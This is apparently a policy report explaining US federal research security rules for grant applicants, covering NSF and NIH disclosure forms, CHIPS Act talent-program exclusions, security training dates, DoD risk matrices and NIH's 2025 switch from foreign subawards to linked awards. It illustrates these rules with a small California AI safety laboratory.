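Suppose a senior scientist at the fifteen-person California laboratory from the first section is named on an NSF proposal in January 2027. She has a $400,000 foundation grant for a related project and $60,000 worth of free computing from a cloud company. She is also an unpaid visiting fellow at a British university, and she held a postdoctoral fellowship in Beijing that ended in 2021.

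| Item | Where it goes in the proposal | After the award |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation grant | Support form, under proposals and active projects, as "current" | A new or additional grant goes in the next project report |
| Computing for the proposed project | Facilities, Equipment and Other Resources | New computing support goes in the next project report |
| Computing for other research, if it takes up some of her time | Support form, under in-kind contributions | New computing support goes in the next project report |
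| Unpaid British post | Biographical sketch, under appointments and positions | No routine update at NSF unless the post brings resources or is part of a foreign government program |
| Past fellowship in Beijing | Biographical sketch, under professional preparation | No update |
| The NSF proposal itself | Support form, as "pending" | No update |

The computing is the hardest item to classify. If the company expects nothing in return for the credits, they may count as an unrestricted gift, which she need not report. If it expects a report on her results, early access to her code or a share of her time, they are not a gift. Companies that give away computing often want something like this, so she should read the terms before relying on the exemption. If she plans to use the credits on the NSF project, the reviewers will want to know about them either way, because the work depends on them.

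Her British post may also need a second entry, on the support form. If the post is only a title, she lists it only on the biographical sketch. If the university lends her a research assistant, and supervising the assistant takes up her time, she must report the assistant as an in-kind contribution. If she spends a month a year on a project there, she must list the project and the month of work on the support form, even though she is unpaid.

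The Beijing fellowship ended more than three years ago, so she can leave it off the list of appointments, but it still belongs with her training. She doesn't report the money, because the support has ended. If she still has duties under the fellowship contract, such as finishing a joint project or recruiting students, the fellowship counts as current and would go on the support form.

The timing depends on the funder. She would report new support to NSF in the project report, and anything she should have disclosed in the proposal through a separate procedure in the award terms. NIH usually requests the support form later, so she would have to update it then. Chapman University tells its NIH-funded staff to update the form when they take a new foreign appointment or discover an earlier omission. Columbia University's *FAQs* also lists newly funded pending projects and new in-kind contributions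 as significant changes. A scientist funded by both agencies may therefore have to tell NIH about a new British post months before it appears on an NSF form.

### Who signs, and what follows from an omission

The scientist signs each form herself, and the signature must be less than a year old when the laboratory submits it. She certifies that the information is current, accurate and complete. The forms also contain the certifications on talent programs and security training. They carry a warning above the signature line that false statements or omissions may lead to prosecution or liability under the False Claims Act.

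Section 223 requires the laboratory to certify that it has made its covered employees aware of their disclosure duties, but not that each of their answers is accurate.

Suppose she leaves out the British post because it is unpaid, and notices a year later. The laboratory should promptly tell NSF and correct the record. NSPM-33 requires agencies to give people a reasonable opportunity to do this, and the penalties in Section 223 apply only to someone who "knowingly" fails to disclose. But the National MagLab's *General Agency* guidance warns that incomplete disclosures increasingly lead to audits and requests for clarification, so even an innocent mistake can take time to resolve.

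If the omission is deliberate, the agency can reject the application, suspend or end the award, or stop all its funding to the person or organization. It can also record the violation in a database that other agencies consult, refer the case to investigators, or begin debarment, which would cut the person or organization off from funding across the government. NSPM-33 adds a milder option, which is to keep the award in place but remove the individual from the work. Where practicable, the agency must tell those affected its specific reason for the penalty and give them a chance to contest it.

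Section 223 also limits when an agency may punish an organization for an employee's omission. The agency may do so only if the organization failed to inform its staff of their disclosure duties, if it knew of the omission and did not fix it before applying, or if the person who knowingly withheld the information owns, controls or substantially influences the organization. The third condition matters little to a state university with thousands of scientists. At a small AI safety nonprofit, however, the founder is often both the director and the lead researcher, so a knowing omission by the founder could put the whole organization's funding at risk.

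These limits apply to the agency's own penalties. The Justice Department can also sue under the False Claims Act, arguing that the government paid a grant it might have withheld if it had known the truth. In such a suit, it only has to show that its claims are more likely true than not, while a criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. This lower standard helps explain why the government could obtain settlements from institutions while several of its prosecutions of individual scientists were failing.

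In October 2023, Stanford University agreed to pay $1.9 million to settle Justice Department allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for twelve faculty members in sixteen proposals to NSF, NASA and the armed services. In May 2024, the Cleveland Clinic agreed to pay $7.6 million over three NIH grants, after allegations that it had not disclosed an employee's support from foreign institutions. No court found either institution liable. Both were large enough to absorb the cost, but a similar case could close a small nonprofit. If a court treated an entire $500,000 grant as the government's loss, triple damages would come to $1.5 million before any further penalties.

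### Whether disclosure protects collaboration

Supporters argue that disclosure allows research to stay open. When the White House announced NSPM-33, it presented the memorandum as a way to let government-supported research take place in an open environment. The reasoning, as in JASON's 2019 advice, is that a funder that knows about a scientist's foreign ties can deal with the few that cause trouble and has less reason to forbid the rest. Universities were fairly receptive. AAU, in *Valuing Both Open Scientific Inquiry and National Security*, called the 2022 guidance encouraging.

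Common forms should also make honest mistakes less likely. A scientist who applies to three agencies no longer has to learn three definitions of support, and the published list of exemptions answers many questions that applicants used to guess at. The government estimates that each of the two forms takes two hours to complete. That is modest for one person, but a proposal with four senior/key personnel would need about sixteen hours.

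The opposing argument is that truthful disclosure can hurt researchers. Section 223 allows an agency to reject an application if the support it discloses violates the law or the agency's terms. NSPM-33 directs agencies to share information from disclosures with investigators where privacy law allows. A scientist might reasonably decide that an unpaid post in China, or even in Britain, is not worth the questions it will raise. Universities add to the pressure when they tell staff to report anything doubtful, as UCCS's *Other Support Disclosure* does with "If in doubt, disclose." This is sound legal advice, but it gives researchers with many foreign ties many more chances to make a mistake.

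Xie and colleagues found a fear of form errors among scientists of Chinese origin, which is consistent with this concern. But their survey predates the common forms, and it can't separate the effect of filling in a form from the effect of watching colleagues face prosecution. The studies of publications and funding have the same problem.

The argument for disclosure seems stronger when agencies weigh a truthful entry than when they automatically refuse an application because of it. Under automatic refusal, a scientist who tells the truth gains only protection against a charge of lying. In 2022, Congress introduced an automatic exclusion of this kind for members of malign foreign talent recruitment programs.

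## 2022 to 2026: what the CHIPS and Science Act added

The CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, best known for its subsidies to semiconductor manufacturers, also contains research security rules for every federal research agency. The rules are codified in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, *The Public Health and Welfare*. Most apply to "covered individuals", people who contribute substantively to a funded project and whom the agency designates as covered. At most agencies these are the senior/key personnel.

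### Malign talent programs

The Act excludes anyone in a malign foreign talent recruitment program from federal research awards, so a lot depends on the definition. One part of it concerns the bargain and the other concerns the sponsor. The bargain must offer the researcher compensation, which can be cash, research funding, free foreign travel, an honorific title or help with a career. In exchange, the researcher must do or accept at least one of the following:

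- transfer nonpublic information without authorization, if a US organization owns it or a federal award paid for it
- recruit other researchers or trainees into the program
- set up a laboratory or company abroad, or take a foreign job, in violation of the terms of a federal award
- sign a contract that they cannot end except in extraordinary circumstances
- take on work that limits their capacity to carry out a federal award or substantially duplicates it
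- apply for and win grants from the sponsoring government, with the foreign organization as the recipient
- leave their US employer or federal funder out of the acknowledgments, contrary to the employer's policies or the award terms
- hide their participation from their employer or the funding agency
- have a conflict of interest or commitment that violates the award terms

The sponsor must be a country of concern, an organization based in one, or a university or talent program on the Section 1286 list. The Act's countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, and any others the Secretary of State adds. The statute joins the two parts of the definition with "and", so a program apparently has to meet both.

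Suppose a university in Singapore offers the California laboratory's senior scientist a visiting chair with free travel if her papers don't mention her American employer. The condition may violate her employer's policies, but the program does not count as malign under the Act, because Singapore is not a country of concern. If she accepted the same contract from a private institute in Beijing, no federal agency could fund a proposal that named her. An honorary title from that institute would not disqualify her unless it came with one of the nine obligations.

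The last obligation on the list is the vaguest. Because the definition covers any "program, position, or activity", a second post in China that takes too much of a scientist's time might qualify, even if nobody involved would call it a talent program.

Congress also protected ordinary scientific contact. Under the U.S. Code, an agency's policy on malign programs may not prohibit researchers from publishing or presenting uncontrolled scientific information, joining international projects based on open and reciprocal exchange, or advising foreign students. This protection does not apply if a university or talent program on the Section 1286 list funds, organizes or manages the activity. For an AI safety researcher at a workshop in Shanghai, the protection therefore depends on who funds or runs the workshop.

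The Act is stricter with staff of federal research agencies than with outside researchers who have federal awards. According to the U.S. Code's *Research Security*, it aims to keep agency staff out of all foreign talent recruitment programs, but outside researchers out of malign ones only.

Covered individuals must certify in the proposal, and every year during the award, that they are not in a malign foreign talent recruitment program. Their employer must certify that these individuals know about the requirement and have complied, and must train them on the risks of such programs. The National Science Foundation plans to extend the yearly certification from principal investigators and co-investigators to all senior/key personnel. According to COGR, an organization that discovers during a Defense Department project that someone is in a malign program has five days to notify the department.

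NSF excludes only a "current party" to a malign program, so a scientist who leaves one can become eligible again. This partly answers the objection that automatic exclusion gives scientists little reason to be honest. The rule does not help a scientist whose contract makes leaving almost impossible, even though the statute treats such a contract as a sign that the program is malign.

Agencies have more discretion over other foreign contracts. They may request copies, and if a contract interferes with or duplicates the funded work, they may replace the researcher, reduce the award, or suspend or end it. Agencies must show that their allegations are more likely true than not and, where feasible, let the people affected respond and appeal.

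### Foreign gifts and the clause against discrimination

Each year, universities that receive NSF money directly must report financial support from any source that is associated with a country of concern and gives $50,000 or more. The reporting year runs from July to June, and a university with nothing to report must still file. Gifts to a university's foundation and money sent through an intermediary count. Parents' tuition payments do not count, but a foreign scholarship can. NSF attributes a personal gift to the donor's country of citizenship, so a university would apparently have to report a $50,000 gift from a Chinese citizen who has lived in California for years.

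The statute imposes this duty only on institutions of higher education, so a nonprofit laboratory does not file the report, though its staff must still fill out their disclosure forms. Another rule that applies only to universities bars them from NSF funding if they have an agreement with a Confucius Institute, a Chinese-funded center for language and culture, and no waiver. According to the U.S. Code, this rule expires in August 2027.

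The one-sentence clause against discrimination requires agencies to carry out these rules in a way that does not "target, stigmatize, or discriminate against" people because of their race, ethnicity or national origin. Scientists can cite it against an agency that selects proposals for review by surname, but it is less useful against a neutrally worded rule about contracts with Chinese institutions. The clause sets no penalty of its own, although it refers to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which already forbids such discrimination in federally funded programs.

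### Training

The Act requires covered individuals to complete research security training within the year before they apply, and their employer must certify that they did. The training covers cybersecurity, international collaboration and travel, foreign interference, the proper use of funds, disclosure, and conflicts of interest and commitment. NSF and three other agencies published four online modules, and the SECURE Center, a research security organization that NSF funds, later condensed them into one. An organization can also write its own course.

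Congress told agencies to have the requirement in place by August 2023, but all the dates below are in 2025 or later. NIH first planned to begin in January 2026, according to UMBC's *Implementation of NIH Research Security Policies*, but it withdrew the notice announcing that date. A government shutdown delayed NSF's start from October to December 2025.

| Agency | When the training certification applies | Details |
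|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Applications due after 1 May 2025 | Applicants certify on the support form |
| Department of Agriculture | In force by September 2025 | Accepts the condensed module |
| NSF | Proposals since 2 December 2025 | Covers all senior/key personnel |
| NIH | Due dates since 25 May 2026 | Organizations must also train senior/key personnel on disclosing other support |
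| NASA | Proposals since 5 August 2026 | Exempts co-investigators who will spend less than 10% of their time on the award, unless the call includes them |
| Department of War | No department-wide certification as of September 2025 | DARPA and the Army Research Laboratory may require training to reduce a specific risk |

The NIH date comes from the University of Maine's *Updated NIH Research Security Training Requirements* (2026), and the NASA rule from NASA's *Research Security Training Requirements* (2026). NASA also requires covered individuals who join a project after the award to complete the training. Its rule applies only to grants and cooperative agreements and exempts contractors, according to NASA's *Research Security Training Requirement for Federal Financial Assistance Funding* (2026).

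The rules for later stages vary. Lehigh University's *Federal Sponsor Requirements Research Security* lists one version that requires new project members to train within the 30 days before they join, and another that requires covered individuals to recertify every year. A small laboratory could avoid most of these differences by having everyone on its proposals take the condensed module each year and keeping the certificates.

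The current form of NSF's rules is temporary. NSF had planned a new edition of its policy guide for fiscal year 2026, but postponed it because the White House budget office was going to revise the Uniform Guidance. Instead, NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) added sixteen revisions to the 2024 edition, including the new research security duties. *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026) describes the replacement that NSF drafted in July 2026, which would write the training and risk assessment rules into the guide itself and let NSF remove a principal investigator or end an award for reasons including "changes in priorities". After the comment period, NSF needs clearance from the budget office, according to the University of Michigan's *NSF releases request for information regarding proposal and award policies and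 procedures*. Until NSF finishes this process, applicants have to read the 2024 edition together with the later notices.

### The $50 million threshold

NSPM-33 also called for security programs at organizations that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science and engineering support. The White House science office defined these programs in July 2024, in a memorandum from its director, Arati Prabhakar. According to Prabhakar (2024), in *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions*, the requirement applies to universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centers. The government averages their federal research funding over three years and adjusts it to 2022 dollars. A program needs four elements:

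- **Cybersecurity.** A university must follow guidance for research institutions from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, within a year of its publication. Other institutions must follow another resource from NIST or a federal research agency.
- **Foreign travel.** Covered individuals who travel abroad for work must take travel security training at least once every six years. The institution must also keep a record of their trips on awards that an agency considers risky enough.
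- **Research security training.** The institution can use the government's modules or its own course. Its own course must give real examples of improper transfers of research and also explain why international collaboration and foreign talent matter to American science.
- **Export controls.** People who work with controlled technology must take training on the export rules.

The memorandum gave agencies up to a year to put their policies into effect and institutions up to 18 months after that, so the last institutions would have to comply around January 2027. But in September 2025, COGR found that the cybersecurity standards and the travel training were still pending, and that several agencies had set no date for certifying programs. SRAI (2024), a society of research administrators, pointed out that the guidelines do not include the wording institutions will have to sign, which makes it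 hard to judge institutions' risk under the False Claims Act.

Almost every AI safety nonprofit is far below the threshold. A nonprofit with 20 employees that spends $300,000 a year on each, including salaries, rent and computing, has a budget of $6 million. Even if federal research grants paid for everything, it would receive only 12% of the threshold. To reach the threshold at the same cost per person, it would need about 167 employees, all paid for by federal research money. Donations from foundations and individuals, which many AI safety groups depend on, do not count. Large computing bills could bring an organization closer to the threshold, but only if federal research money paid for them.

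A nonprofit below the threshold must still meet the Act's requirements for training and talent program certifications, which have no minimum size. The program requirement, which depends on an organization's size, comes from NSPM-33 instead. In a footnote to her memorandum, Prabhakar acknowledges this and leaves training at smaller organizations outside the memorandum's scope. She also tells agencies to avoid disadvantaging smaller institutions when making awards. This should prevent an agency from favoring a university just for having a security office, although an applicant would find it hard to prove such favoritism.

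### Review before an award

A certification can establish whether a researcher is in a malign program, but most foreign ties do not involve such a program, and agencies have to decide which of these other ties matter. NSF and the Department of Defense each developed a method for doing this.

NSF's *Trusted Research Using Safeguards and Transparency (TRUST)* (2024) describes a decision tree with three branches. Analysts in NSF's research security office first check whether anyone on the proposal holds a current post with an organization of concern or has research support from one. They then look for posts and support that the researchers failed to disclose. Finally, a team of five or six people, including NSF scientists and program staff, considers these findings together with the possible national security uses of the research. The team may consult security experts from other agencies. If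 the team finds enough risk, NSF and the applicant's institution work out how to reduce it.

The pilot on quantum proposals began in fiscal year 2025. *Getting to 'Yes'* (Zhang, 2024) reports that the analysts checked for positions at organizations on the Entity List, Chinese military companies, institutions on the Section 1286 list and similar bodies. Rebecca Keiser, then NSF's research security chief, gave three examples of how NSF could mitigate risks: explain its concerns to the researchers, have them give up money from a worrying source, or require more frequent reports so that it would notice if the work moved into a sensitive area.

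Congress had asked NSF for a list of research areas with security implications. JASON, which had also advised NSF in 2019, found that such a list could restrict harmless work and still miss less obvious risks. NSF therefore advised against a list and chose to judge each project separately. That approach seems reasonable for AI safety, where a project on a sensitive topic is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a study of how to stop models from helping with cyberattacks might publish only defenses, or it might produce a working attack tool.

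Case-by-case review also has weaknesses. Kelvin Droegemeier, who ran the White House science office during President Trump's first term, warned that applicants would write proposals to avoid triggering a review. Concerning features might then appear only in annual reports, which NSF examines less closely. NSF also receives more than 43,000 proposals a year, and Keiser said her office was "very nervous" about reviewing all of them this way. NSF planned to extend TRUST to other technologies, possibly including AI, but its July 2026 draft guide still treated TRUST as a pilot.

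The Defense Department's method was more explicit. Its *DoD Component Decision Matrix to Inform Fundamental Research Proposal Mitigation Decisions* (2024), an early 2024 version of the 2023 matrix, considers four factors and sorts each finding by date. The cutoffs are 10 October 2019, when the department warned universities about foreign influence, and 9 August 2022, when the CHIPS and Science Act became law.

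| Factor | Mitigation required, or rejection if none is possible | Mitigation recommended | Mitigation suggested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent programs that impose one of the nine obligations | Participation since August 2022 | Participation between October 2019 and August 2022 | Earlier participation, or a co-author who has participated since October 2019 |
| Money from a country of concern or an organization connected to it | Current funding | Funding between October 2019 and August 2022 | Limited or partial funding before October 2019 |
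| Patents on US-funded research, filed first in a country of concern or on behalf of an organization connected to one | Not disclosed in the proposal | Disclosed in the proposal | Undisclosed patents filed first in other foreign countries |
| Posts at organizations on four restricted lists | Affiliation since October 2019, or association since August 2022 | Affiliation before October 2019, or association between the two dates | Association before October 2019, or a co-author from a listed organization since then |

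An "affiliation" is a post that brings a reward or an obligation. A post with neither is called an "association." From August 2024, the department also had to refuse any proposal that included someone taking part in a malign program.

If the California laboratory's director held an unpaid post, with no obligations, at a listed university in Beijing, the department would require mitigation because the association is current. Giving up the post might be enough. If the same post had ended in 2021, the department would only recommend mitigation. For a colleague who only writes papers with someone at that university, mitigation would be "suggested", and under the matrix co-authorship should not be a basis for rejection. Working with researchers in China would need no mitigation if none of the four factors was present.

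The matrix had gaps. For example, funding from China that began in 2023 and ended before the proposal fits none of the funding rows. The results also depended on how well each military agency applied the matrix. The agencies had to send the department summaries of their reviews and rejections twice a year, but the matrix contains no commitment to publish them. Without published figures, it is hard to tell how often mitigation saved a proposal from rejection.

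The agencies also did not agree on a common standard. NIH had its own matrix, and the Energy Department was developing one. Keiser worried that a fully shared approach would be reduced to the "lowest common denominator", but she also thought it unacceptable for one scientist to work under three different mitigation plans. Managing several plans at once would be even harder for a nonprofit without a research security office.

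Both methods relied mainly on mitigation, and neither treated collaboration with China as disqualifying in itself. The Act also contained one narrow list-based ban, which barred companies on the Section 1260H list from NSF's technology directorate and two Commerce Department programs. In 2026, a new Department of War matrix and an NSF policy applied list-based bans much more widely.

### Who has to do what

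The table compares a university above the $50 million threshold with a 20-person nonprofit, each applying to NSF as the main recipient of a grant.

| Duty | University above the threshold | 20-person nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure forms for senior/key personnel | Yes | Yes |
| Exclusion of participants in malign talent programs | Yes | Yes |
| Talent program certifications by individuals, with the proposal and yearly | Yes, but yearly only for principal investigators and co-investigators so far | Same |
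| Certification that staff know and have followed the talent program rule | Yes | Yes |
| Research security training in the 12 months before a proposal, with certifications by individuals and the organization | Yes | Yes |
| Copies of foreign contracts and other support agreements, ready for NSF to request | Yes | Yes |
| Possible security review before an award | Yes | Yes |
| Institutional program for cybersecurity, travel, training and export controls | Yes, once agencies require certification | No, but export law still applies |
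| Yearly report of support from countries of concern worth $50,000 or more per source | Yes | No |
| Certification about Confucius Institutes | Yes, unless it has a waiver | No |
| Plan for training in responsible research, including security threats and export controls | Yes | No |

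## 2025 to 2026: NIH ends foreign subawards

On 1 May 2025, NIH stopped making awards that paid foreign partners through subawards. NIH still funds research abroad, but a foreign partner that carries out part of a new American-led project now needs its own NIH award. The research security rules in the CHIPS and Science Act mostly concern people and their foreign ties, and don't stop an American laboratory from paying a partner in Britain.

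Under the old system, NIH typically made one award to a lead organization in the United States. The lead signed an agreement with the foreign partner, paid it out of the grant, and answered to NIH for the whole project. NIH had no direct relationship with the partner. Becker's Hospital Review's *NIH blocks US grant recipients from funding foreign collaborators*, citing Nature, reports that NIH funded about 3,700 of these subawards in 2024 and spent about $500 million a year on them. That is roughly $135,000 per subaward, if both figures cover the same group.

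### What NIH said was wrong

Federal law requires recipients to report every subaward of $30,000 or more, including those that start smaller and later grow past that amount. In its notice of 1 May, NIH (2025) wrote that some recipients did not report accurately, and that this was particularly concerning for foreign subawards because of national security. NIH wanted to be able to account for "each dollar spent". The notice includes no estimate of how much money was missing from the reports.

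The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had already traced federal money to three Chinese institutions. Its review, *Federal Research* (2023), found that between 2014 and 2021 Wuhan University received one direct NIH grant of $200,000, and the three institutions received seven subawards worth over $2 million in total. GAO warned that it might have missed some funding, partly because of limits in the federal reporting requirements.

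The health department's inspector general examined a more controversial case in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor*. The American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance had three NIH awards worth about $8 million and passed $1.8 million of this to eight partners, including the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The inspector general concluded that NIH had identified potential risks in the research but had not monitored it effectively.

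### From the halt to linked awards

The halt took effect the day NIH announced it. NIH would no longer make any award that included a foreign subaward, and it stopped considering requests to add a foreign partner to an ongoing project. The halt also covered noncompeting continuations, which are the yearly installments of grants NIH has already approved. Becker's reported that the change did not affect current awards, and NIH did say it would not revise them retroactively, but a project in the second of its five years could still lose its foreign subaward when the third installment came due.

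NIH described the halt as a "temporary pause" until it had a new structure. NIH (2025) suggested that researchers move the foreign work to the United States, pause it and reapply later, or begin winding down the project. If the work could be done in the United States, the lead could keep the money and spend it there. If the project was no longer viable without the foreign partner, NIH would negotiate an end to the award. It promised funds for an orderly shutdown of foreign sites where stopping suddenly could harm human participants or laboratory animals.

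On 18 July, NIH (2025) made an exception out of concern for patients. If a foreign site did research with human subjects, NIH's institutes could move the site's funding into a separate supplement to the main award. A project that only analyzed data about cells did not qualify. The exception covered existing projects and applications submitted by 1 May, and institutes could decline to use it, even for a clinical trial. Each supplement covered one foreign organization and had its own yearly financial report. Recipients could not shift money between the main award and a supplement during a budget period, but they could ask to change the split for later years. The exception lasted only until the project next had to compete for funding.

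NIH announced the permanent structure on 12 September. An American organization submits a single application for all the partners, under the code PF5 for a grant or UF5 for a cooperative agreement. Reviewers assess the project as a whole. If NIH then considers funding it, the agency splits the application and gives each foreign partner a separate "linked" award, coded RF2 for a grant or UL2 for a cooperative agreement (NIH, 2025).

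NIH (2025) required the new structure for applications due on or after 25 January 2026, but researchers could not use it right away. On 25 September 2025, UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-155 New Application Structure for NIH-Funded International Collaborations* (2025) told the university's scientists that NIH had no call open to projects with a funded foreign partner. NIH had planned to publish a general PF5 call by late November. It posted the call on 20 January 2026, began accepting applications on 25 April, and set the first deadline for 25 May. NIH says projects from that round can start in April 2027 at the earliest. A team that was about to apply with a foreign partner when the halt began could wait almost two years for its first payment.

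### What NIH still pays for

Many people took the halt for a ban on all foreign funding, but NIH ended only one way of paying for work abroad.

| Arrangement | Does NIH allow it? | How |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign partner does part of an American-led project and the lead pays it through a subaward | No | – |
| Foreign partner does the same work with its own NIH money | Yes | Linked award, through a PF5 or UF5 application |
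| Foreign consultant advises the project | Yes, unless the call excludes it | Ordinary grant |
| Foreign company sells the project unique equipment or supplies | Yes | Ordinary grant |
| Foreign partner collaborates without NIH money | Yes, if the call allows foreign components | Ordinary grant |
| Foreign organization leads its own project | Yes, if the call accepts foreign applicants | Direct award |

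An American lead institution cannot avoid the new structure by calling its foreign partner a consultant. Johns Hopkins University's *Foreign Sites and Supplements FAQs* (2025) says that a foreign organization's involvement counts as a subaward if it has a significant role in designing, developing or carrying out the project. A group in Leeds that runs half of the experiments would therefore count as a subaward, though a statistician there who comments on the analysis plan would probably be a consultant.

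Work by an unpaid partner abroad may still count as a foreign component, NIH's term for a significant part of a funded project carried out outside the United States. NIH applies the term "whether or not grant funds are expended", so the lead has to declare the collaboration.

NIH did not exclude any country in its notices on subawards, and it wrote in September 2025 that it did not intend to limit which organizations were eligible. But its director, Jay Bhattacharya, said at a House hearing in March 2026 that foreign collaboration could still happen under the new system, though "not with countries of concern". An American lead with a partner in China would be unwise to rely on the notices alone.

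### One project with a British partner

Suppose the fifteen-person California laboratory from the first section wants NIH money to study how often chatbots give patients unsafe medical advice. A university in Manchester would run the same tests with British patients. The California part costs $400,000. The Manchester part costs $108,000, which is $100,000 in direct costs plus the 8% NIH adds to foreign awards for overhead. For simplicity, assume both amounts would have been the same under the old system.

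```
Before May 2025

NIH -- $508,000 --> California laboratory -- $108,000 --> Manchester

With linked awards

NIH -- $400,000 (PF5) --> California laboratory
NIH -- $108,000 (RF2) --> Manchester
```

The laboratory still writes most of the application. It has to explain in the overall section why the project needs an international partner and how the two organizations would settle a dispute. Manchester's part gets its own budget and a research plan of up to six pages. Reviewers mark this part "Recommended" or "Not Recommended" instead of scoring it separately, according to NIH's *What Are the Components of a Collaborative International Research Project (PF5) Application* (2026).

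Reviewers also consider whether the foreign partner offers talent, resources, populations or conditions that are not readily available in the United States or that add to existing US resources. British patients might meet this test because they use a different health system. A partner whose only advantage is good staff who already know the project would find it harder to meet, although "unusual talent" could cover an exceptional team. NIH used these criteria for foreign applicants before 2025 and now applies them to partners that would previously have received subawards.

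Manchester used to deal mainly with the laboratory. Now it also has to do the following:

- Provide a letter, signed by an official who can bind the university, that accepts the role of award recipient.
- Register in SAM.gov, the US government's database of award recipients, for which it first needs an identification code that NATO countries use for suppliers.
- Register with Grants.gov and with eRA Commons, NIH's own system for managing grants, where the project leader also needs an account.
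- Send NIH its own information on ethics approvals and on the other support of its key staff.
- Comply with the terms of its award and file its own financial reports.

Registration can take six weeks or more. Manchester may apply with a placeholder number, but it must finish registering before NIH makes the award, and a delay could hold up its money. CU Anschutz's *Resources for Foreign Collaborators for NIH PF5 Activity Code* adds that foreign partners, as direct recipients, must comply with NIH's grant policies, certain national policy requirements and legislative mandates. A large British university probably has an office that can handle this, but a small research institute with no history of US funding may decide that $108,000 is not worth the work, especially since the overhead allowance is only $8,000.

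Manchester cannot pass any of its money to another foreign organization. If it wants a hospital in Nairobi to test a Swahili version of the chatbot, the hospital must have its own part of the application and its own award.

The new structure has some advantages for both organizations. Manchester gets its money from NIH instead of depending on a small nonprofit to pay its invoices, and the laboratory no longer has to oversee Manchester's accounts. NIH's *Submitting Applications with International Collaborations* (2026) lists the direct legal relationship with each partner and better tracking of funds as benefits.

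But the laboratory also loses some control. NIH may fund all, some or none of the parts of an application, so the laboratory could win its own award while Manchester gets nothing. The laboratory would also find it harder to move money to Manchester halfway through the project if recruiting patients there proved expensive, because the two now have separate awards. And the laboratory can charge its own overhead on the first $50,000 of a subaward to an American organization, but not on a foreign partner's linked award. At an overhead rate of 40%, it would receive $20,000 less by choosing Manchester over a partner in Ohio.

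### When no call fits

NIH publishes many specialized calls, for example on one disease or one method, and most were not written for linked awards. As of February 2026, only the general PF5 call supported funded international collaborations, according to the University of Washington's *NIH Proposals & Awards with International Components* (2026). That call has no budget limit, accepts American nonprofits and companies as well as universities, and covers anything from a single project to a large research center. But an application to the general call is not judged by a specialized call's criteria and does not compete for any money an institute has set aside for that specialized call.

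Since 25 September 2026, applicants have been able to get around this problem by filling in the forms of the general PF5 call but following the deadlines and review criteria of a specialized call that participates in the arrangement. According to NIH's *Collaborative International Research Project (PF5)*, they must name the specialized call in a signed cover letter and ask NIH to review their application alongside the others. The arrangement is not available for fellowships, institutional training grants, individual career awards or small business grants.

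If the project cannot use the specialized call and the general call is unsuitable, the American lead has only a few choices. It can keep the foreign partner as an unpaid collaborator, hire one of the partner's scientists as a consultant for a limited role, do the work in the United States, or wait for another call. The foreign partner could also apply for its own grant where NIH accepts foreign applicants, but the two halves of the project would compete separately, and one might not be funded.

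### Whether direct awards solve the problem

Bhattacharya told the House hearing that when he joined NIH he found a GAO report on insufficient oversight of foreign collaborations, and he presented the new system as the response. 27 UNIHTED, a group of current and recent NIH staff, objected in *Foreign collaboration* (2026) that NIH had dealt with GAO's concerns before he arrived. The group openly opposes the director, but it is right about the dates. In January 2024, NIH began requiring foreign subrecipients to give access to their laboratory notebooks and data at least once a year. It later added checks on progress reports, and GAO marked its recommendation as implemented.

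This does not settle the question, because those measures mostly helped NIH learn what research its partners had done. They did little about subawards missing from the spending reports, which was the main reason NIH gave for the halt. NIH also had no direct relationship with the partners. A separate award with its own payment account fixes that part of the problem, because the money no longer passes through an organization that might fail to report it.

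Better tracking did not require the almost two-year gap for some new projects, which occurred because NIH stopped the old system before the new one was ready. NIH could have kept existing subawards going while it built the new system, and withheld money from the recipients that did not report. It has not explained in its notices why it rejected this option.

Direct awards also help only if NIH monitors the recipients. The Washington Times (2023) reported on an inspector general's review of foreign grant recipients in fiscal years 2019 and 2020. NIH had never obtained the great majority of the audit reports that the surveyed recipients were supposed to provide. When it received a report that called for monitoring, it failed to follow up 70% of the time. The new structure will give NIH many more foreign recipients to monitor. If its follow-up has not improved, NIH will know which partners received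 money but may not know how they spent it.

### What GAO found in 2026

Tracking money is also of limited use against foreign interference that researchers conceal. GAO returned to this subject in October 2026 with *Research Security*, a review of how NIH manages the risk. NIH had implemented 14 of the 15 federal requirements GAO examined, on disclosure, talent programs, training and information sharing. It was still working with other agencies on the remaining requirement, the certification of research security programs at large institutions.

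GAO mainly criticized NIH for relying heavily on what researchers and institutions report about themselves. When NIH assesses risk before an award, it generally does not check these disclosures against outside sources unless it has received an allegation. It also does not ask for all past affiliations, and it requires disclosure of a foreign collaboration only if a significant part of the funded project takes place abroad. Because interference often involves hidden ties, GAO thought NIH should determine when it needs further controls, such as verification.

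From 2017 through 2025, NIH received 697 allegations of possible foreign interference and found disclosure violations in 264 cases, or 38%. NIH or the researcher's institution took action in 223 of these, for example by barring someone from working on awards. The figures do not measure how common interference is, because they leave out ties that nobody noticed and because a disclosure violation can be anything from a hidden laboratory to a forgotten appointment.

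NIH (2026) counted 273 cases up to 12 June 2026 in which it had contacted institutions. The most common source of concern was agency staff who noticed discrepancies between grant documents and published materials. This is compatible with GAO's finding, because staff can notice a foreign affiliation printed on a paper even though NIH does not routinely look for one before making an award.

The linked awards do not address this weakness. If an American scientist secretly runs a second laboratory in China without NIH money, there is no foreign award to track. Verification would be more likely to find the laboratory, and NIH would not have to change how it pays a declared partner in Manchester.

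In May 2026, Science's *U.S. researchers face new restrictions on publishing with foreign collaborators* (2026) reported that some NIH units were privately telling grantees to request permission before publishing with anyone at a foreign institution, even if all the work took place in the United States. The account came from researchers and concerned individual units, not a published NIH-wide rule. If the account is accurate, these units were asking for much more than the subaward policy requires.

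### Domestic partners and other fields

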